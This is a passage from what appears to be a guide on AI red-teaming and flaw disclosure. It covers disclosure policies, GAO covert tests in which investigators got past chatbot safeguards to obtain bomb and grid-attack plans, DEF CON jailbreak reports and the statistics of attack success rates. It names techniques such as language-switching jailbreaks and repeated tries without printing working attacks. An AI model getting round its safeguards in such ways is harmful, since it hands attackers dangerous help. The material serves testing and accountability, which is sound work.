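The third case is a model called Inkwell, which anyone can download. Testers find a short string of text that switches off its refusals, including those about ransomware. Thousands of people have downloaded copies that the developer cannot recall. The weakness meets the first two conditions but not the third, so it isn't a security vulnerability by Transluce's definition. The 60-day limit therefore doesn't apply, and Transluce would have to judge the case individually.

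It would probably withhold the string. The policy has an exception for information whose release would foreseeably do more harm than good, and Transluce says this applies "especially for open weight models". The testers could still announce that the weakness exists and how serious it is. People who run Inkwell could then add their own filter or use another model, and the developer could repair the next version. The string itself might stay secret indefinitely, since waiting wouldn't make the existing copies any safer. The hardest flaw to fix would then have no deadline, but a deadline wouldn't help because the developer can't repair those copies.

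Transluce may also publish without first warning a developer if the developer has retaliated against researchers or has no reasonable disclosure policy promising them safe harbour. This gives developers a reason to make that promise, but their customers bear some of the risk if they don't. Binding nondisclosure agreements override the policy, and Transluce may sign them in return for privileged access. Testers with such access may therefore be less free to publish than those without it, though Transluce promises to follow the spirit of its policy as far as an agreement allows.

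### Reports, legal protection, bounties and a coordination centre

A tester can follow a policy like this only if developers accept reports and don't punish the people who send them. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors, offers four proposals to make this easier, which Longpre and Appel summarise in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

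The first is a standard flaw report. The tester records the system, the time, what went wrong, how to reproduce it and which policies the behaviour violates, and adds tags to help the developer decide what to fix first. For flaws in a model's outputs, the tester should also report how often the failure occurs on relevant prompts. This would help with the attack that works 2 per cent of the time, because a developer who knew the rate would not give up trying to reproduce it after ten attempts.

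The second proposal is legal wording for a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test a system in good faith and within set rules. Companies' terms of service may forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and either phrase, read broadly, would cover a lot of red teaming. Longpre and Appel want developers to rule out legal action unless there is evidence that a researcher broke the company's rules for testing.

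Researchers who study behaviour may need this promise more than those who look for security holes. Harley Geiger, coordinator of the Hacking Policy Council, told the Stanford HAI workshop that the law should explicitly protect research into risks such as bias, toxicity and harmful outputs, as well as security research. Otherwise, someone studying ShelfBot's flattery might have less protection than someone looking for a way into the shop's customer database.

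A developer's promise also covers only the developer's own claims. When the AI agents under test in July 2026 broke into other organisations, the laboratories couldn't waive those organisations' right to complain.

The third proposal is flaw bounties, which are payments for reporting flaws. Many companies' bounties cover only security flaws in their AI systems, but Longpre and Appel would also include safety and trustworthiness. A bounty at DEF CON in 2024 paid people to document flaws in a language model. Payment can attract testers who couldn't do the work unpaid. But if the terms forbid publication, the developer is partly paying testers to keep their findings private.

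The fourth is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would receive reports and pass them on to the companies concerned, including data suppliers, model developers and the sites that host models. With the quiz trick, the testers would not have to guess who uses Quill and whose models might share the weakness. But the centre would hold a large collection of attacks that still worked, so it would need excellent security and a strict rule about who received what.

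Parts of this system existed by late 2026, some of them since before the paper. In *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, Cohen and Sherrets cite a flaw bounty that their company had supported with Anthropic. HackerOne sells bounty programmes and contributed to the paper, so it has both a commercial interest in the proposal and experience of running such programmes. Longpre and Appel list HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Humane Intelligence as organisations that already offer suitable reporting interfaces. Transluce, an evaluator, has adopted the idea of safe harbour by making its advance notice depend partly on it.

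A common report form seemed further off, given the gaps that Longpre, Zhu and colleagues found in existing reporting systems. In September 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the AI industry had no formal process for reporting incidents publicly. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators, but not to the public.

The closest US counterpart to the coordination centre is a clearinghouse that President Trump ordered in June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the executive order, directs agencies to work with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to find software vulnerabilities and distribute patches. That could help a hospital whose computers have a known bug, but the clearinghouse has no stated role in telling a pharmacy that its chatbot flatters customers or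 in warning rival developers about a jailbreak.

A developer that runs a bounty may not have adopted the paper's legal wording. Testers need to read the developer's current terms before they start and check whether the promise covers harmful outputs as well as security bugs.

### Arguments for and against withholding

Lee (2024) writes in *No Safety Without Standards* that publishing red-team results helps others reduce harm and hold companies to account, but can also give attackers a blueprint. Lee compares this with biology, where scientists who share dangerous findings openly can put everyone at risk. The comparison works best for a finding like Inkwell's string, which attackers could use immediately and developers could not remove from existing copies. Withholding an attack also keeps it useful as a test.

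There are good arguments against withholding findings too. Secrecy doesn't stop an attacker from finding the same weakness, and it leaves users and other developers unaware that they need protection. A developer under no public pressure may put off an expensive fix. Readers also can't tell whether a withheld attack is real or exaggerated. A company that mainly wants to avoid embarrassment can use danger as an excuse, and outsiders can't easily check that claim without seeing what was withheld.

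The decision depends largely on whether the testers can describe the flaw without giving the attack away. If they announce that a secret string disables Inkwell's refusals, an attacker still has to find the string, so it is sensible to warn the public and keep the string secret. Describing the quiz trick gives away most of the attack, which is to ask for a quiz. The testers then have to choose mainly between waiting and publishing, so a firm deadline matters more.

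Another option is to give the full evidence to an independent body that can confirm the finding without publishing the evidence. Lee suggests sending red-team results, along with records of how the developer responded, to a central organisation that could compare them and decide what to publish. This would address the worry about exaggeration if people trusted the organisation, which would be easier if they knew its rules.

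### The White House's unpublished framework

In August 2026, the US government decided to keep its rules for reviewing AI models private. Trump's June order had told agencies to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Under it, developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and could help choose which partners got it early. The order also called for a classified process to measure models' hacking abilities and set the threshold at which the framework would cover them, but it didn't classify the framework itself.

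On 3 August, a White House official announced that the framework was complete but wouldn't describe it. The official said that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Officials reviewed it with selected companies the next day. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) then reported that the administration did not intend to publish it, and the White House declined to comment. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) observed that outsiders couldn't tell at that point whether the reason was national security, a wish to avoid outside experts' input, or something else.

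Some of the contents leaked. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks. According to a person familiar with the briefing, the framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Models with downloadable weights appear to be outside it. Quill might therefore qualify for review, but Inkwell would not, even though nobody could recall it after release.

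Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the framework's secrecy "baffling" and argued that secret, voluntary rules were no way to regulate such an important technology. In a statement in Rocco's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, Brad Carson, president of the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compared the framework to banking rules and argued that auditors outside a bank have to know what counts as a violation. Nolan found that smaller laboratories and developers of open models feared customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval.

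On 1 September, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes the framework as giving the executive branch power over which companies may release products and which customers get access. The June order expressly rules out a mandatory licence. But Forlini reports that in the same month the government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by imposing export controls, then worked with the company on security before the models returned. Developers who remember this might hesitate to decline a voluntary review.

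The most careful criticism came in a letter of 9 September from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than two dozen other groups, from both the left and the right (Gold, 2026). They accepted that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold parts of the White House AI framework, but argued that it had a duty to disclose the framework's standards, requirements and structure. They also wanted Congress to see the framework while drafting its own rules.

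On 30 October, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, and gave its legal reasons. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that it did so despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) sets out the reasons. For the framework itself, a seven-page document, the government cited national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and an exemption for privileged government communications. Another 28 records were messages to AI laboratories identifying trusted partners, whose names the government said it had derived from confidential customer lists. It also said it could not reasonably separate out any part of the records for release. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims.

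Some of this secrecy is defensible. If the government published its exact tests, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign government could learn which abilities worried American officials. But the June order already classifies the tests and the threshold separately, so a public version of the framework could leave them out, along with the security arrangements for storing models during a review. There seems to be less reason to withhold who runs the review, what kinds of model qualify and what happens when reviewers find a problem.

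The national security claim is also hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. That exemption applies to classified information, but the official had been defending the right to keep unclassified material private. The government may have classified the framework later, or the official may have been speaking imprecisely. More than ten weeks after the framework was completed, the public still had few ways to judge how it worked. In mid-October, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI...*, Conner (2026) was still asking which models it covered, who could see it and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

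This makes it hard to know what would happen to a red-team finding from one of these reviews. According to Axios, the final framework contains no process for public incident reporting. If government reviewers discovered the quiz trick in Quill, they might tell its developer, but no published rule would entitle the pharmacy using Quill to a warning.

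## Writing a finding so that others can check it

Once a team has decided what to release, it has to write up the finding so that others can check it. For a software bug, a list of the steps that trigger it is often enough. But a model's answers vary, so the testers also have to show how often the failure happens.

### Why one bad output is weak evidence

A patient tester can get one bad output from almost any system. If a model behaves properly 99 per cent of the time, a tester who sends 100 unrelated prompts has a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure, and one who sends 300 has a 95 per cent chance. A model that behaves properly only 70 per cent of the time would usually fail sooner, but a screenshot of one failure would not show the difference.

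To tell these models apart, a reader needs a failure rate. Suppose testers write 40 prompts before seeing any of a model's answers, send each prompt once and count 12 failures. The rate is 30 per cent. Another 40 prompts of the same kind would probably give a somewhat different count, so the testers should also report a range. The usual choice is a 95 per cent confidence interval, which comes from a method whose ranges contain the true rate in about 95 of every 100 samples. A formula that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927 works well for small samples. If p is the observed rate, n is the number of prompts and z is 1.96, the ends of the interval are:

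(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 12 failures in 40 prompts, this comes to (0.348 ± 0.150) ÷ 1.096, or about 18 to 45 per cent. The testers have good evidence that the model often fails on prompts like these, but they don't know whether it fails on a fifth of them or nearly half.

If the testers had sent 4,000 prompts and picked out the same 12 failures, the rate would be 0.3 per cent, with an interval of about 0.2 to 0.5 per cent. A reader who sees only the 12 transcripts can't tell which of the two models produced them, because calculating the rate requires the total number of prompts. The lower rate might still matter, since a model that received a million such requests a day would fail about 3,000 times a day.

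The interval accounts only for chance in the sample of prompts, not for a judge who miscounts or for prompts unlike anything a real user would type. The formula also treats every attempt as independent. ShelfBot spoiled the ending in 28 of 100 conversations, which gives an interval of 20 to 37 per cent. But the testers held five conversations about each novel, and a chatbot that spoils a novel once may well be more likely to spoil it again, so the interval is probably too narrow.

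### Generative Red Team 2

In August 2024, the volunteer-run AI Village at DEF CON tried to get hackers to produce this kind of evidence. Its previous exercise had rewarded single examples of bad behaviour. AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* argued that a developer could dismiss each such example as statistically irrelevant, and asked participants to demonstrate a tendency instead. It also invited people to attack the reporting process, because the organisers expected the process to break down and wanted to learn how.

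*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-day event at which 495 participants prepared 200 flaw reports. They tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a second model that screens requests and replies for harm. A panel from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, the UL Research Institutes, judged each report on site, considering whether the flaw was significant, whether the evidence supported it, and whether the behaviour contradicted OLMo's model card. The organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool.

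The organisers had deliberately filled the card with claims that no model could live up to. In an account published by CSET, one of its researchers who took part wrote that the card's claims included one that OLMo would refuse at least 95 per cent of toxic questions about members of minority groups. One toxic answer doesn't contradict that claim, because even at a refusal rate of exactly 95 per cent, a fair set of 20 such questions would produce at least one toxic answer 64 per cent of the time. Four or more toxic answers would occur less than 2 per cent of the time, so a participant who found four in 20 would have had a reasonable case against the card, provided that they had chosen the questions in advance.

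The event's software logged every prompt and reply, so participants couldn't show the panel the failures they found and hide the rest. Spot checks of the logs showed that, in several reports, the participant's argument didn't match their own data.

On the first day, many participants submitted single prompts that had got past the safeguards. AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* explains that the panel responded by raising the bounty from $50 to $500 for showing that the model card needed changing. It also added a $50 tier for a single valid prompt that broke the card's promises. The panel reviewed all the reports again and paid more than 20 of these smaller bounties, mostly for jailbreaks. It then stopped accepting jailbreaks for the $50 tier because people could mass-produce them.

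One participant, a security engineer, was annoyed first by the refusal to accept single prompts and then by the new rule on jailbreaks. After several conversations with the panel, the engineer produced more systematic evidence and earned $2,350, nearly a third of the total paid. McGregor and colleagues believe the engineer would have given up without the early $50 payments. They recommend a limited reward for single examples and a larger one for systematic flaws.

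CSET's researcher also began with a jailbreak, which worked by switching between languages. The next day the organisers required reports in English, because the panel had trouble grading replies in Japanese and Korean. The researcher then looked for gaps in the model card and noticed that it didn't mention legal advice. When asked to summarise a nonexistent Nevada bill on "AI sanitation", OLMo described its contents and gave it a bill number. The researcher submitted eight such prompts with a success rate for each. The panel asked for 20, so the researcher wrote 12 more, and the finding won the prize for best single submission. The organisers added a warning to the card that OLMo's advice was no substitute for a qualified professional's.

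The Allen Institute had already ruled out legal advice in another document, which participants hadn't seen. The finding was correct about the card but would have been wrong about the developer's documentation as a whole. A flaw report should therefore identify the document that the behaviour contradicts.

The panel also learned from the reports that when WildGuard flagged a request, the software sent it back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse, which OLMo could fail to follow. Panel members had expected the software to return a fixed refusal. The more permissive setting made jailbreaks easier. Participants could not see this setting, and many of their reports described its effects. An accurate report could therefore fail to hold for someone who connected the same two models in the stricter way.

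McGregor and colleagues conclude that a flaw report is a scientific argument and that judging one is a "mini-peer review". The comparison fits the amount of work involved. The panel had to judge about 100 reports a day, so it did the easiest checks first and sent most reports back at that stage, usually because they gave a single example of a known type of failure. Other reports needed a reviewer who knew the law or could recognise a dangerous chemical formula. The panel most regretted not having a simple tool for participants to label each output by hand. The available automated scoring had caused more confusion than benefit.

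The comparison is weaker on independence. Academic peer reviewers don't usually work for the organisation a paper criticises, whereas the Allen Institute's staff helped decide whether their own model card was wrong. AI Village tried to compensate by recruiting volunteers to take the participants' side, offering independent experts for disputes and promising to publish every report and appeal. Most of the paper's authors worked for the Allen Institute or UL, so the paper is largely the judges' own account of how they judged. The judges had little to lose by accepting a report on an open research model, but a company facing bad publicity would have more reason to send reports back.

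### What to state, and why

The lessons of DEF CON overlap with several sets of written guidance. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) propose a standard summary of the circumstances of an evaluation, based on 25 earlier papers and interviews with ten experts. STREAM is a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests. AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?* is the Canadian contribution to a series by an international network of government bodies that test AI. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) gives a developer's view. The list below combines their advice with lessons from what went wrong at DEF CON, and adapts both to red-team findings.

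1. State the claim and whom it concerns. "Ordinary users will sometimes see this" needs a different test from "a determined attacker can get this". OpenAI also separates claims about a model's abilities from claims about its safeguards, since a refusal can hide an ability.

2. Identify the whole system, including the model version, product, date, settings, tools and safeguards, and how the safeguards connect to the model. At DEF CON, that connection alone made jailbreaks easier.

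3. Quote the promise or policy that the behaviour breaks, and say where it appears. Otherwise the developer can reply that the system is working as intended.

4. Explain how the testers chose the prompts, and whether they had seen any answers first. Include at least one example, with the dangerous parts removed if necessary, so that readers can judge whether a real person might send something similar.

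5. Count every attempt, including practice runs, abandoned ones and repeats of the same prompt. Without this number, 12 failures could mean 30 per cent or 0.3 per cent.

6. Report the effort in hours, computing and money, along with the testers' skills and tools. OpenAI cites a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute in which a tenfold increase in the amount of text the model could process improved performance by up to 59 per cent. Scores were still rising at the largest budget, so even that result was no ceiling.

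7. Describe the judge and the rule for a failure, and say how many outputs people checked and how often they disagreed. The Canadian note warns that a model acting as judge can misclassify refusals systematically, which would push the whole result in one direction.

8. Give the rate with an interval, and explain what sort of prompts it covers. The Canadian note recommends intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has an interval of 74 to 89 per cent.

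9. Include a comparison, such as the same request without the attack, as in the ShelfBot report. For dangerous information, also compare what a person could find without the model, so that readers can judge how much the model added.

10. Report what else might explain the result and how the testers checked. The evaluators at METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. After they discounted successes that came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests, the estimate fell to about six. A red team can make a similar mistake by counting fluent but useless instructions as dangerous.

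11. Name who did the testing, who paid, what access the testers had and whether the developer could review the report before publication. Readers can then allow for possible bias.

12. Say what the report leaves out, why, and whether an independent body has seen it and confirmed the result, so that readers know whether they have only the testers' word for it.

13. State which results would have changed the conclusion, and what would make the finding out of date, such as a new model version or filter. Readers can then tell whether the test could have come out against the testers' expectations, and when to stop relying on it.

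Filling in all 13 items takes time, and Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that the extra reporting could burden small organisations. A volunteer who finds that ShelfBot flatters novelists can probably cover most of the list in a page. If there is time for only a few items, someone trying to repeat the test will first need the exact system, the number of attempts and the rule for what counts as a failure.

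### What reports omit, and where the guidance conflicts

Staufer and colleagues checked 20 reports on advanced models from 2023 to 2025 for this sort of context, scoring each report 0, 1 or 2 for how thoroughly it covered each topic. A high score therefore indicates full reporting rather than good testing. The average was 1.25 for what the testers evaluated but only 0.35 for their access and resources. It was 0.15 for integrity, meaning how the organisation chose and paid the testers and whether they had conflicts of interest. None of the reports said what would make its results out of date. A three-point scale is crude, but the gaps are large enough that a finer scale would be unlikely to close them.

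The STREAM results are more detailed and concern a narrower kind of test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checks the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against the STREAM checklist. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by one or more reports, and eight of those were met fully. No report met the other seven, even partly. All three reports omitted an example question, a full account of how the testers had tried to draw out the model's best performance, and the conditions under which the company would have reached a different conclusion.

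One of their examples shows how a small omission can mislead. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59 per cent on a virology test, which suggests no progress. But OpenAI had used an easier version, in which the model picks a single answer. The test's makers later gave both models the recommended version, in which a model must pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 per cent against o1's 35. OpenAI did mention the format, but only a reader who knew the test well could have realised that it might obscure a difference between the models.

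All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and they accept that others might score the reports differently. But they had two people assess most of the tests separately, and they invited the companies to object before publication. The results cover only reports from spring 2025, and this version of STREAM excludes red teaming. Its criteria apply fairly well to red teaming, but the 16 out of 23 figure does not measure how developers report jailbreaks.

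The guidance conflicts most clearly over money and independence. Audit Cards would disclose how testers were chosen and paid, and the Canadian note recommends disclosing their relationship with the developer. OpenAI's closing list of what reports should include has neither. The omission is notable because OpenAI selects outside evaluators itself and asks those testing its models' abilities to run at least a baseline with its own tool, Codex. But OpenAI also advises evaluators to test as hard as a capable attacker would, which goes against its commercial interest because harder tests tend to make its models look more dangerous.

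There is also a conflict between measuring average performance and finding worst cases. The Canadian note explains an interval as a guide to how a model would do on similar questions. OpenAI's advice on safeguards is to look for the strongest credible attack within a stated budget. It gives the example of experts at the UK AI Security Institute, who found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked across all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied, and then built software to apply it automatically. An average over their earlier failed attempts would have been a poor measure of the danger once they had found it. But a hospital couldn't use the success rate of that one attack to estimate how often its staff will see harmful replies to ordinary questions. Testers who searched for an attack and then measured it should report the two stages separately and measure the success rate on prompts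 they didn't use in the search.

The guides also differ on how much to reveal. Reed and colleagues want at least one real example, redacted if it is dangerous, and suggest that developers show the full method to an outside body that can vouch for it. The Canadian note suggests using made-up examples for the most sensitive material and withholding from the public any details of the method that could help an attacker. Trusted governments and evaluators would get fuller details, and developers who can fix the vulnerabilities would be told what they are. The Canadian approach is safer for a jailbreak, but it makes the public more dependent on a few institutions, so the testers should at least say which of them have confirmed the finding.

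Finally, STREAM asks whether a developer recorded in advance what would change its mind. OpenAI's list has no equivalent, although the company's internal policy uses "indicative thresholds". Such a record would be valuable in a red-team report because people who have spent a week attacking a model can usually find some reason to call the result important.

### The November 2026 covert tests

On 18 November 2026, news outlets reported that Claude, ChatGPT and other chatbots had produced viable attack plans in covert tests. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) was among the first reports. The underlying document is *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress. Senator Maggie Hassan had requested the study.

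In spring 2026, GAO investigators tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most-used AI platforms. They randomly assigned each platform to one of two scenarios, a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties or an attack on the electrical grid. Two platforms produced information for building and detonating a bomb in a vehicle, a third for attacking substations with a drone, and the fourth for attacking them with firearms. Every platform's safeguards intervened at some point, by refusing, removing information or suspending the account, but the investigators got past them with common techniques. Each plan took less than 12 hours to produce.

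GAO supplies several items on the list. It names the four products, explains why it chose them, gives an upper limit on time and says how it judged the results. Its staff did research and surveillance and interviewed experts, including a bomb squad commander, but they checked only the parts of the plans they could check safely. The report also includes the four companies' comments. GAO isn't selling tests or competing with the companies, so it has less to gain from a frightening result than many evaluators do, though as a congressional watchdog it may still welcome attention.

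A reader can conclude from this that in spring 2026 government investigators got information from each of the four platforms that could help with an attack. The safeguards detected a problem but didn't stop the investigators. The finding doesn't depend on how often the attempts succeeded, because a single workable plan would be serious.

A reader can't conclude that Claude or ChatGPT produced a bombing plan, because GAO identified the platforms only as A to D and randomised the letters. If a reader knows only that two of the four produced bombing plans, the chance that those two were Claude and ChatGPT is one in six. ABC News' opening sentence could give the impression that all four produced bombing plans, though the story later explains the two scenarios.

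A reader also can't work out how often the attacks would succeed, because investigators ran the experiment once with each platform, according to ABC News. One success in one attempt gives a Wilson interval of about 21 to 100 per cent for the success rate, and each attempt was a session of up to 12 hours rather than a single prompt. Pooling the platforms to get four successes out of four would mix different products and different attacks. Nor can a reader use the results to rank the platforms, since a bomb plan may be harder or easier to obtain than a drone plan.

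It is also unclear how much the AI added. On the web page for *Artificial Intelligence*, GAO acknowledges that the information "wasn't new" and says the platforms combined it within hours rather than weeks or months. That would be a considerable advantage for an attacker. But the summary doesn't describe a second team planning the same attacks without AI, so the comparison looks more like an informed estimate than a measurement.

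The findings may already have been out of date when they appeared, about seven months after the tests. All four companies told GAO that they had since improved their models and safeguards. GAO redacted the model information and specific results, so outsiders can't rerun the tests on the same versions or find out whether the improvements work. The companies could get the findings on request and are better able to check.

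GAO had good reason to withhold the prompts and the plans, but less dangerous details would have made its summary more informative. The summary indicates that each platform's safeguards intervened and that investigators got past them. It doesn't give the number of prompts, refusals or suspended accounts. Those counts would be of little help to an attacker, and they would let readers judge whether the safeguards delayed the investigators for minutes or for most of a day.

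## Reproducing a result and comparing it with others

Suppose a second team repeats the test in the ShelfBot report. It asks for the same quiz on the same 20 novels, five times each, and gets the right murderer in 11 of 100 conversations, whereas the first team got it in 28. One team may have made a mistake, or both may have measured correctly. Six things commonly cause a gap like this, and most of them leave evidence in the results.

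1. The model has changed. The rate usually shifts on a particular date and stays at its new level, often by different amounts for different topics. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested Grok 4.3 and its successor, Grok 4.5, two weeks apart. They found ten jailbreaks that worked reliably on biology requests in the older model and none in the newer one, which did no better in the other four areas.

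2. A hidden part of the system has changed. Developers run filters alongside the model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5's classifiers, and can adjust them without renaming the product. Signs of this include refusals in identical wording, and different results through the website and the programming interface.

3. The outputs are random. Repeated tests then scatter around one value. Two tests of 100 conversations can differ by ten points through chance alone, though a gap of 17 would be unusual.

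4. The prompts differ. If the first team withheld its prompts, the second has to write its own. If the first team published them, the developer may have trained the model to refuse them, in which case exact copies fail and reworded ones still work. Timm and colleagues adapted public jailbreaks for their tests because they expected companies to have blocked the well-known wording.

5. The judge differs. Two judges then give different scores to the same transcripts, as with the 37 and 28 that two rules produced for ShelfBot.

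6. The testers had different instructions. They then write different attacks, so the kinds of failure they find change as well as the number.

The teams can narrow this down by changing one thing at a time. They can swap transcripts to see whether their judges agree. The first team can also rerun its own prompts, and if it now gets about 11 too, ShelfBot has probably changed. If the shop has retired the old version, nobody can repeat the original test, and a failed replication doesn't show that the original finding was wrong.

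### How instructions change the results

In their November 2026 study, Feffer and colleagues measured the effect of instructions by holding almost everything else constant. They took the instructions from five real exercises, run by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set to target harm to people's autonomy, physical harm or psychological harm, at three levels of detail, which produced 45 sets. A single attacker model wrote 100 prompts from each of these, refined them automatically, and tried them on five open-weight models.

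When the instructions included worked examples, 21.7 per cent of attacks succeeded, against 14.4 per cent when they didn't. The rate was lower when the instructions defined the harm, at 15.1 per cent against 18.7. Medium-length instructions did worst, at 14.9 per cent, compared with 18.0 for short and 19.2 for long. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, such as the target model and the type of harm, short instructions did better than long ones.

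The level of detail in the instructions had larger effects for some models and types of harm than on the overall success rates, which were 18.3 per cent for the broadest instructions, 16.1 for the intermediate ones and 17.3 for the most detailed. On one older Mistral model, attacks on autonomy succeeded 23.8 per cent of the time with the broadest instructions and 9.7 per cent with the most detailed. For psychological harm, across all five models, the most detailed instructions had the highest success rate, at 22.7 per cent. If one company tested its model with broad instructions and another used detailed ones, a reader could easily mistake the effect of the instructions for a difference in safety.

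The evidence is stronger for the type of harm and the level of detail, which the researchers varied themselves, than for examples and definitions, which came with the original five documents. With only five documents, which also differ in many other ways, it is hard to isolate the effect of any one feature. Even with the target model included as a factor, the statistical analysis explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in whether attacks succeeded.

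The main patterns reappeared when the researchers used a more advanced proprietary model as the attacker and, separately, as the target. They are withholding the model's name until formal publication, so nobody else can repeat this part of the study yet.

### When two success rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement*, a January 2026 paper by six Microsoft researchers, sets out conditions for comparing attack success rates. It starts with an analogy from medicine. If 65 per cent of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40 per cent on the standard one, doctors care about these figures because they estimate what would happen to future patients. Comparing two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the standard one would tell doctors very little, however many patients took part.

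An attack success rate is also an estimate. To say what it estimates, the researchers define a threat model with three parts. The first, s, is the true rule for whether a reply counts as a failure. The second, 𝒟, is the range of harmful requests that matter, with their probabilities. The third, 𝒞, covers the conditions, such as the attacker's resources and knowledge. When the attacker makes one attempt per request, the quantity of interest is:

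α = P(s(L(P); P) = 1), with P drawn from 𝒟

Here L(P) is the reply of system L to request P, so α is the chance that a randomly drawn request produces a real failure. (For a jailbreak, the attacker changes the request before sending it.) Nobody observes α directly. Testers have a limited set of prompts in place of 𝒟 and a judge, J, in place of s. According to the Microsoft researchers, two success rates can be meaningfully compared if they meet two conditions:

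1. Conceptual coherence. The two values of α must be worth comparing, in the sense that knowing both would support a claim such as "system A is safer than system B".
2. Measurement validity. Each success rate must be a valid measurement of its own α, which requires suitable prompts and an accurate judge.

Their main example of incoherence is a comparison by Huang and colleagues of two attacks on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat model. One attack, GCG, adds a computer-generated string of text to the request, and the testers judged a single reply to each final prompt. The other, Generation Exploitation, varies the settings that control how the model chooses its words. The testers collected eight replies at each of 49 settings and used a scoring model to pick the worst of the 392. The reported success rates were 31 per cent for GCG and 89 per cent for Generation Exploitation. But a request with a 1 per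 cent chance of success on each try will succeed at least once in 392 independent tries 98 per cent of the time, so the 89 per cent partly reflects the number of tries.

The Microsoft team reran the second attack on two Llama 2 models. The success rate for a single reply stayed at about 20 per cent at nearly every setting, which suggests that most of the apparent advantage came from the extra tries. The team also took 160 supposedly harmful requests from a study of 17 jailbreak methods and sent each one to the smaller Llama 2 model 50 times without any jailbreak. At least one reply succeeded for 83 per cent of the requests, compared with 88 per cent for the best jailbreak in the original study. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but anyone who claims a new jailbreak is powerful should first check that it works better than repeating the request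 without one.

Measurement can fail even when two teams are trying to measure the same thing. If a judge catches a share TPR of real failures and wrongly flags a share FPR of harmless replies, the expected success rate is:

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In the researchers' example, two systems each fail half the time, and the judge is right about 80 per cent of the replies from each. Their figures imply that the judge catches 76 per cent of system A's failures and wrongly flags 16 per cent of its harmless replies, which gives a measured success rate of 46 per cent. For system B, it catches 90 per cent of failures and wrongly flags 30 per cent of harmless replies, which gives a rate of 60 per cent. System A therefore looks safer by 14 percentage points, although both systems fail equally often. Something similar has happened with real models. Two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's safe answers for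 harmful ones because of their distinctive style, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

Test prompts can also fail to break the rules they are meant to break. The study of 17 methods reported success rates above 80 per cent on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for requests that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activity. When the Microsoft team read the ten requests, they found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two requests that were plainly allowed. A model that answers the borderline or allowed requests may be behaving as its developer intended.

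Few published comparisons would fully meet both conditions. Others can still be useful if the difference between systems is too large for the likely errors to explain. A judge that misses a quarter of failures and rarely flags harmless replies could make a true failure rate of 60 per cent look like about 45 per cent, but not 2 per cent. If testers report the judge's errors separately for each system, as the researchers recommend, readers can work out whether those errors might explain the gap. The conditions don't apply to red teaming that only aims to show that a failure exists, such as GAO's covert tests.

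### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes results for a test of how well safeguards hold against people seeking help with chemical weapons. A single attempt succeeded 1.4 per cent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

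1 − (1 − p)^k

For Astra, 0.986 to the power of 50 is about 0.49, so 50 attempts would give a 51 per cent chance of at least one success. The table applies the formula to the three models whose chemical results appear on the tracker's front page.

| Independent attempts | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 2.3% | 5.7% |
| 10 | 13% | 21% | 44% |
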